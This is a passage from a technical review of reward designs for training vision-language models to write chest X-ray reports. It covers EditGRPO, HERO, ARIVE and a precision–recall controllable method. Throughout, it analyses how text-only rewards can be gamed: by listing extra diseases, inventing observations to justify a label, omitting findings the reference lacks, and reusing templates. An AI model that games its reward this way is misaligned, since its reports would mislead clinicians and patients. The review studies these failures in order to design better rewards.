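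GRPO learns only from the model's own drafts, so a model that calls everything normal never gets a better draft to learn from. Zhang, Malon and colleagues (2025) saw this in *EditGRPO* when they applied GRPO to a general model without SFT. Its macro disease F1 was 0.097, compared with 0.334 for a model trained only with SFT.

Their solution is to add corrected drafts to the group. The model writes five drafts for each image, and a program makes an edited copy of each one, using the first of these rules that applies:

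- If a sentence contradicts the reference, replace it with the reference's sentence.
- If a sentence contains a medical term that the reference doesn't support, replace it with a similar sentence from the reference, or delete it if there isn't one.
- If the draft lacks a term from the reference, append the reference sentence that contains it.

In the worked example, the program would replace candidate A's "There is no pleural effusion" with the sentence about a small left effusion. The edited copy would score higher than the original, and training would make the replacement sentence more likely for this image. The program might not correct candidate C, which puts the effusion on the wrong side. It treats terms as equivalent if their vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.6, and the similarity between "left" and "right" may well exceed that.

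The reward is the sum of RadGraph F1, CheXbert F1 and RaTEScore, which compare only text, and the corrections also come from the reference report. If a draft describes a real effusion that the radiologist left out, the program may delete the description. Both the corrected example and the score then train the model to omit the effusion.

| Training on MIMIC-CXR | Micro disease F1 | Macro disease F1 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN |
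|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.514 | 0.334 | 0.294 | 0.358 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.478 | 0.304 | 0.296 | 0.350 |
| SFT, then GRPO without dividing by the spread | 0.547 | 0.348 | 0.296 | 0.363 |
| The same, with edited drafts | 0.559 | 0.367 | 0.284 | 0.383 |

The last two rows show the effect of the edits. GREEN, which was not part of the reward, rose by 2.0 points out of 100, but RadGraph F1, which was, fell. Not dividing by the group's spread raised micro F1 by 6.9 points, much more than the edits did. This fits the earlier argument that the division magnifies trivial differences between drafts.

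The edits helped more on PadChest-GR, a collection the models had not trained on. The average of seven scores there was 0.174 after SFT, 0.193 after GRPO without the division and 0.260 with edited drafts. One Boston hospital's stock sentences are probably less useful on this collection, so the gain is harder to attribute to imitating them.

In the same paper, a model trained with SFT on IU X-ray had an F1 of 0 for the five common diseases but still scored high on GREEN (0.581) and RaTEScore (0.645). Training with edited drafts raised GREEN to 0.652 but the five-disease F1 to only 0.084. No radiologist judged the reports, and Zhang and colleagues say human evaluation is still necessary.

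### Setting the balance between missed and unsupported findings

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, let the user favour recall, for example in screening, or precision, when confirming a diagnosis. Their clinical reward is

R = λ × precision + (1 − λ) × recall,

where precision and recall compare the draft's disease labels with the reference's, and λ is between 0 and 1. For each training example, the program picks a random λ and uses it in the reward. It also feeds λ into the text decoder, where small networks use it to rescale and shift the decoder's internal features. The model therefore learns to write differently for different values of λ, and a user can change the balance later without retraining. The clinical reward makes up 90% of the total and word overlap the rest.

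In effect, λ sets the guessing threshold. Suppose a draft has precision P, and stating one more disease would bring its number of positive labels up to n, the number in the reference. If the extra disease is right with probability p, precision changes by (p − P)/n on average and recall rises by p/n. Stating the disease raises the reward when

p > λP.

With P = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 at λ = 1, 0.15 at λ = 0.3, and zero at λ = 0, where listing every disease earns the full score.

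In the tests, precision rose and recall fell as λ increased from 0 to 1, and F1 was highest at λ = 0.3. The next table compares the λ = 0.3 model with one trained by the same method on word overlap alone. The counts per 100 positive labels in the references are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Reward | Found | Missed | Unsupported | Missed plus unsupported | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
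| Word overlap only | 39.6 | 60.4 | 32.9 | 93.3 | 0.459 |
| With clinical reward, λ = 0.3 | 65.6 | 34.4 | 64.3 | 98.7 | 0.571 |

The clinical reward raised F1 by a quarter, but total errors rose slightly because the model found 26 more of the reference's labels and added 31 unsupported ones. That could be worthwhile for screening, but it isn't evidence that the model reads images better.

The reward compares labels from two texts and never uses the image, so a model could raise its recall by listing more diseases. Higher precision at the same recall would be better evidence that the model is reading the image. The labeller also counts uncertain findings as positive, so "pneumonia cannot be excluded" can receive the same reward as a firm diagnosis.

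Two sample reports suggest that the model still relies on a template. One describes overexpanded lungs and the other an enlarged heart, but five of the second report's six sentences appear word for word in the first. Chen and colleagues removed repeated sentences from all reports before scoring them, so the results don't show how often the model repeated itself. They leave a study with human readers to future work.

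### Agreement between reasoning and conclusion

In *HERO*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write the findings as its reasoning and then summarize them as a list of 14 disease labels. One of the nine rewards is a faithfulness score that checks each disease in the text, the list and the reference.

| Reference | Text and list | List only | Text only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
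| Disease present | +1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Disease absent | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The penalty for an invented disease is halved if the text also describes it. A model that has learned to list an effusion can therefore reduce the penalty by inventing an observation to support it. Stating a disease in both places scores better than leaving it out only when its probability is above 3/7 (about 0.43), so the score doesn't encourage wild guessing. But the score averages only over diseases that the reference explicitly affirms or denies. If the reference doesn't mention fractures, an invented fracture doesn't lower this score, although other rewards may penalize it.

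The average, C, also controls how much the model learns from each draft. Training multiplies the draft's whole update by σ(5C), which is 0.99 when C is 1, 0.5 when C is 0 and 0.08 when C is −0.5. This is meant to limit learning from poorly supported drafts, but it also shrinks the updates that discourage bad drafts, so the model learns less from a draft full of false findings than from one with a few.

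The ablations don't show clearly how much the gate helps. Removing it lowered RadGraph F1 from 0.354 to 0.298 and GREEN from 0.498 to 0.461. It also lowered RadCliQ from 1.178 to 1.036, which the paper lists among the losses even though a lower RadCliQ is better. Another version without the gate had a RadGraph F1 of 0.343 and a GREEN score of 0.518. On both of these metrics, the two versions without the gate differ more from each other than the better one does from the full method.

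Agreement between text and list was a weak test of correctness. A model trained only with SFT already scored 0.953, and HERO scored 0.980. Yet 51.0% of the diseases that HERO's text describes as present or possible are not positive in the reference, almost the same as the 51.6% for the SFT model.

HERO did improve in other ways. Per 100 diseases in the references, its labels included about 61 correct diseases and 42 unsupported ones, compared with 42 and 31 after SFT. Missed and unsupported diseases together fell from about 89 to 81, because the drop in missed diseases was larger than the rise in unsupported ones. The consistency rewards probably contributed little to this improvement, because faithfulness and agreement have weights of only 0.07 and 0.02, while the two rewards for correct diagnoses have a combined weight of 0.56.

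Zhao and colleagues also tested the reports on 500 studies that people had labelled for disease. HERO's micro F1 was 0.523, against 0.510 for the best competing model. This reduces the concern that the gains came from errors in the reference labels, but CheXbert still labelled the generated reports and no radiologist graded them. All nine rewards rely on text and labels, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't link findings to regions of the image.

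### Inspecting the anatomy before writing

Huang and colleagues' model, ARIVE, examines parts of the X-ray as it reasons. It outputs the coordinates of a box around a region, such as the heart. A program crops that region and adds it to the model's input, and the model describes it before continuing. After supervised fine-tuning, the team trained ARIVE with GRPO on four equally weighted rewards: disease labels in the reasoning, disease labels in the report, RadGraph F1 and the accuracy of the boxes.

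The box reward uses intersection over union, the area that the predicted and annotated boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It also deducts 0.05 for each box beyond the expected number. This reward depends on the image more than the others do, because the annotations show where the organs are in that patient's X-ray. But a correct box around the heart earns the same reward whether the model calls the heart normal or enlarged.

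A model could also earn much of this reward from general knowledge of anatomy. Organs appear in similar places in most chest X-rays, and a box of the right size that is shifted by a tenth of its width and a tenth of its height still scores 0.81/1.19, or 0.68. The regions also depend on the reference report, because a language model selected them from what the radiologist had mentioned.

The ablation used MIMIC-ABN, a set of abnormal studies whose reports include only abnormal findings. Removing the box reward lowered macro disease F1 from 0.408 to 0.396, well within the full model's 95% interval of 0.372 to 0.433. Removing the reward for labels in the report made the model better at locating organs, with average box overlap rising from 0.474 to 0.493, but made its reports worse, with micro F1 falling from 0.545 to 0.526.

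The crops made a clearer difference. On 142 studies, before any reward training, adding crops to the reasoning raised macro F1 from 0.310 to 0.413 for the reasoning and from 0.374 to 0.411 for the report. On the full MIMIC-CXR test set, however, GREEN was 0.335 for a model trained to write only the report, 0.314 with text-only reasoning and 0.320 with crops. GREEN exceeded the report-only model's score only after reward training, when it reached 0.360.

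A radiologist who could see the images but didn't know the source of each report graded 100 cases from 1 to 5. ARIVE averaged 3.47, the general model Qwen3.5 3.51 and the original reports 3.88. Yet ARIVE had beaten Qwen3.5 on every automatic clinical score, including RadGraph F1 (0.271 against 0.200). Qwen3.5 made 216 observations that the references didn't contain, compared with 66 for ARIVE. Huang and colleagues suggest that the radiologist accepted some of these because the references were imperfect. The radiologist didn't grade reports that ARIVE produced before reward training, so the study can't isolate the effect of the rewards.

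An error in the model's reasoning can also carry over into the report. In one case, ARIVE described a mildly enlarged heart in its reasoning and repeated the claim in the report, although the reference didn't mention it. In a separate sample of 100 cases, the reasoning fully supported 95.8% of the reports' claims, but this only measures whether two texts by the same model agree.

Visible reasoning may still help a reviewer. The radiologist found significant errors in eight of these 100 reports when reading them without the reasoning, and in 11 when rereading them with it two weeks later. The median review time rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds. A second reading might have found more errors even without the reasoning, and no comparison group reread the reports that way.

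### Rewards that check the image

None of these five methods has a reward that takes the image as input. Schwartz and colleagues' RadRef shows that a score can do so, and a training reward could too, in several ways. The calculations below are illustrations, not experimental results.

The simplest redesign would reward a draft for agreeing with a disease classifier run on the X-ray. Typical wording alone wouldn't earn this reward when the classifier labels the patient's image abnormal. The report-writing model also couldn't change the classifier's output by rephrasing the draft, whereas it might change the score given by a judge that reads text.

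The main objection is that the report generator would learn the classifier's mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have an effusion, and the classifier misses four of them and wrongly reports an effusion in eight other patients. A report generator that copies the classifier gets full marks despite these 12 errors, while one that reports every patient correctly loses marks for those 12 patients.

Whether this is better than using the reference depends on the disease. At the omission rates that Kobayashi and colleagues found, the reference would omit only about two of these 20 effusions but nearly half of enlarged hearts. A good classifier could therefore be more reliable for enlarged hearts, but one trained on labels taken from reports may learn the same omissions.

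A developer could penalize a claim only when neither the reference nor the classifier supports it. If the reference's and classifier's errors are independent, this rule would spare most correct claims of effusions that radiologists left out. It would also fail to penalize invented effusions in the eight healthy patients whom the classifier got wrong.

Another option is to make the model mark each abnormality on the image. MAIRA-2 already writes findings with boxes that show their location, and a reward could compare these with boxes drawn by radiologists. Candidate C's box would be on the wrong side of the chest and earn nothing. These boxes are harder to guess without using the image than the outline of the heart, although a model could still guess some of them because common abnormalities have common locations. Drawing the reference boxes takes radiologists' time, and using a detection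 model instead would bring back inherited errors.

A third check needs no other image model. The developer gives the generator a different patient's X-ray and measures how much the probability of each sentence changes:

D = log p(sentence | correct image) − log p(sentence | other image).

If the model gives "no pneumothorax" a probability of 0.9 with both the correct image and a different one, D is 0, and the sentence probably comes from wording learned in training rather than from the image. If it gives "small left pleural effusion" a probability of 0.6 with the correct image and 0.1 with the other, D is ln(0.6/0.1), or about 1.8.

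If D were the only reward, it would favour unusual claims over true statements of normal findings. D also measures whether the model used the image, not whether it interpreted the image correctly. A fold of skin can look like the edge of a collapsed lung, and a model that mistakes the fold for a pneumothorax would get a high D for a false finding.
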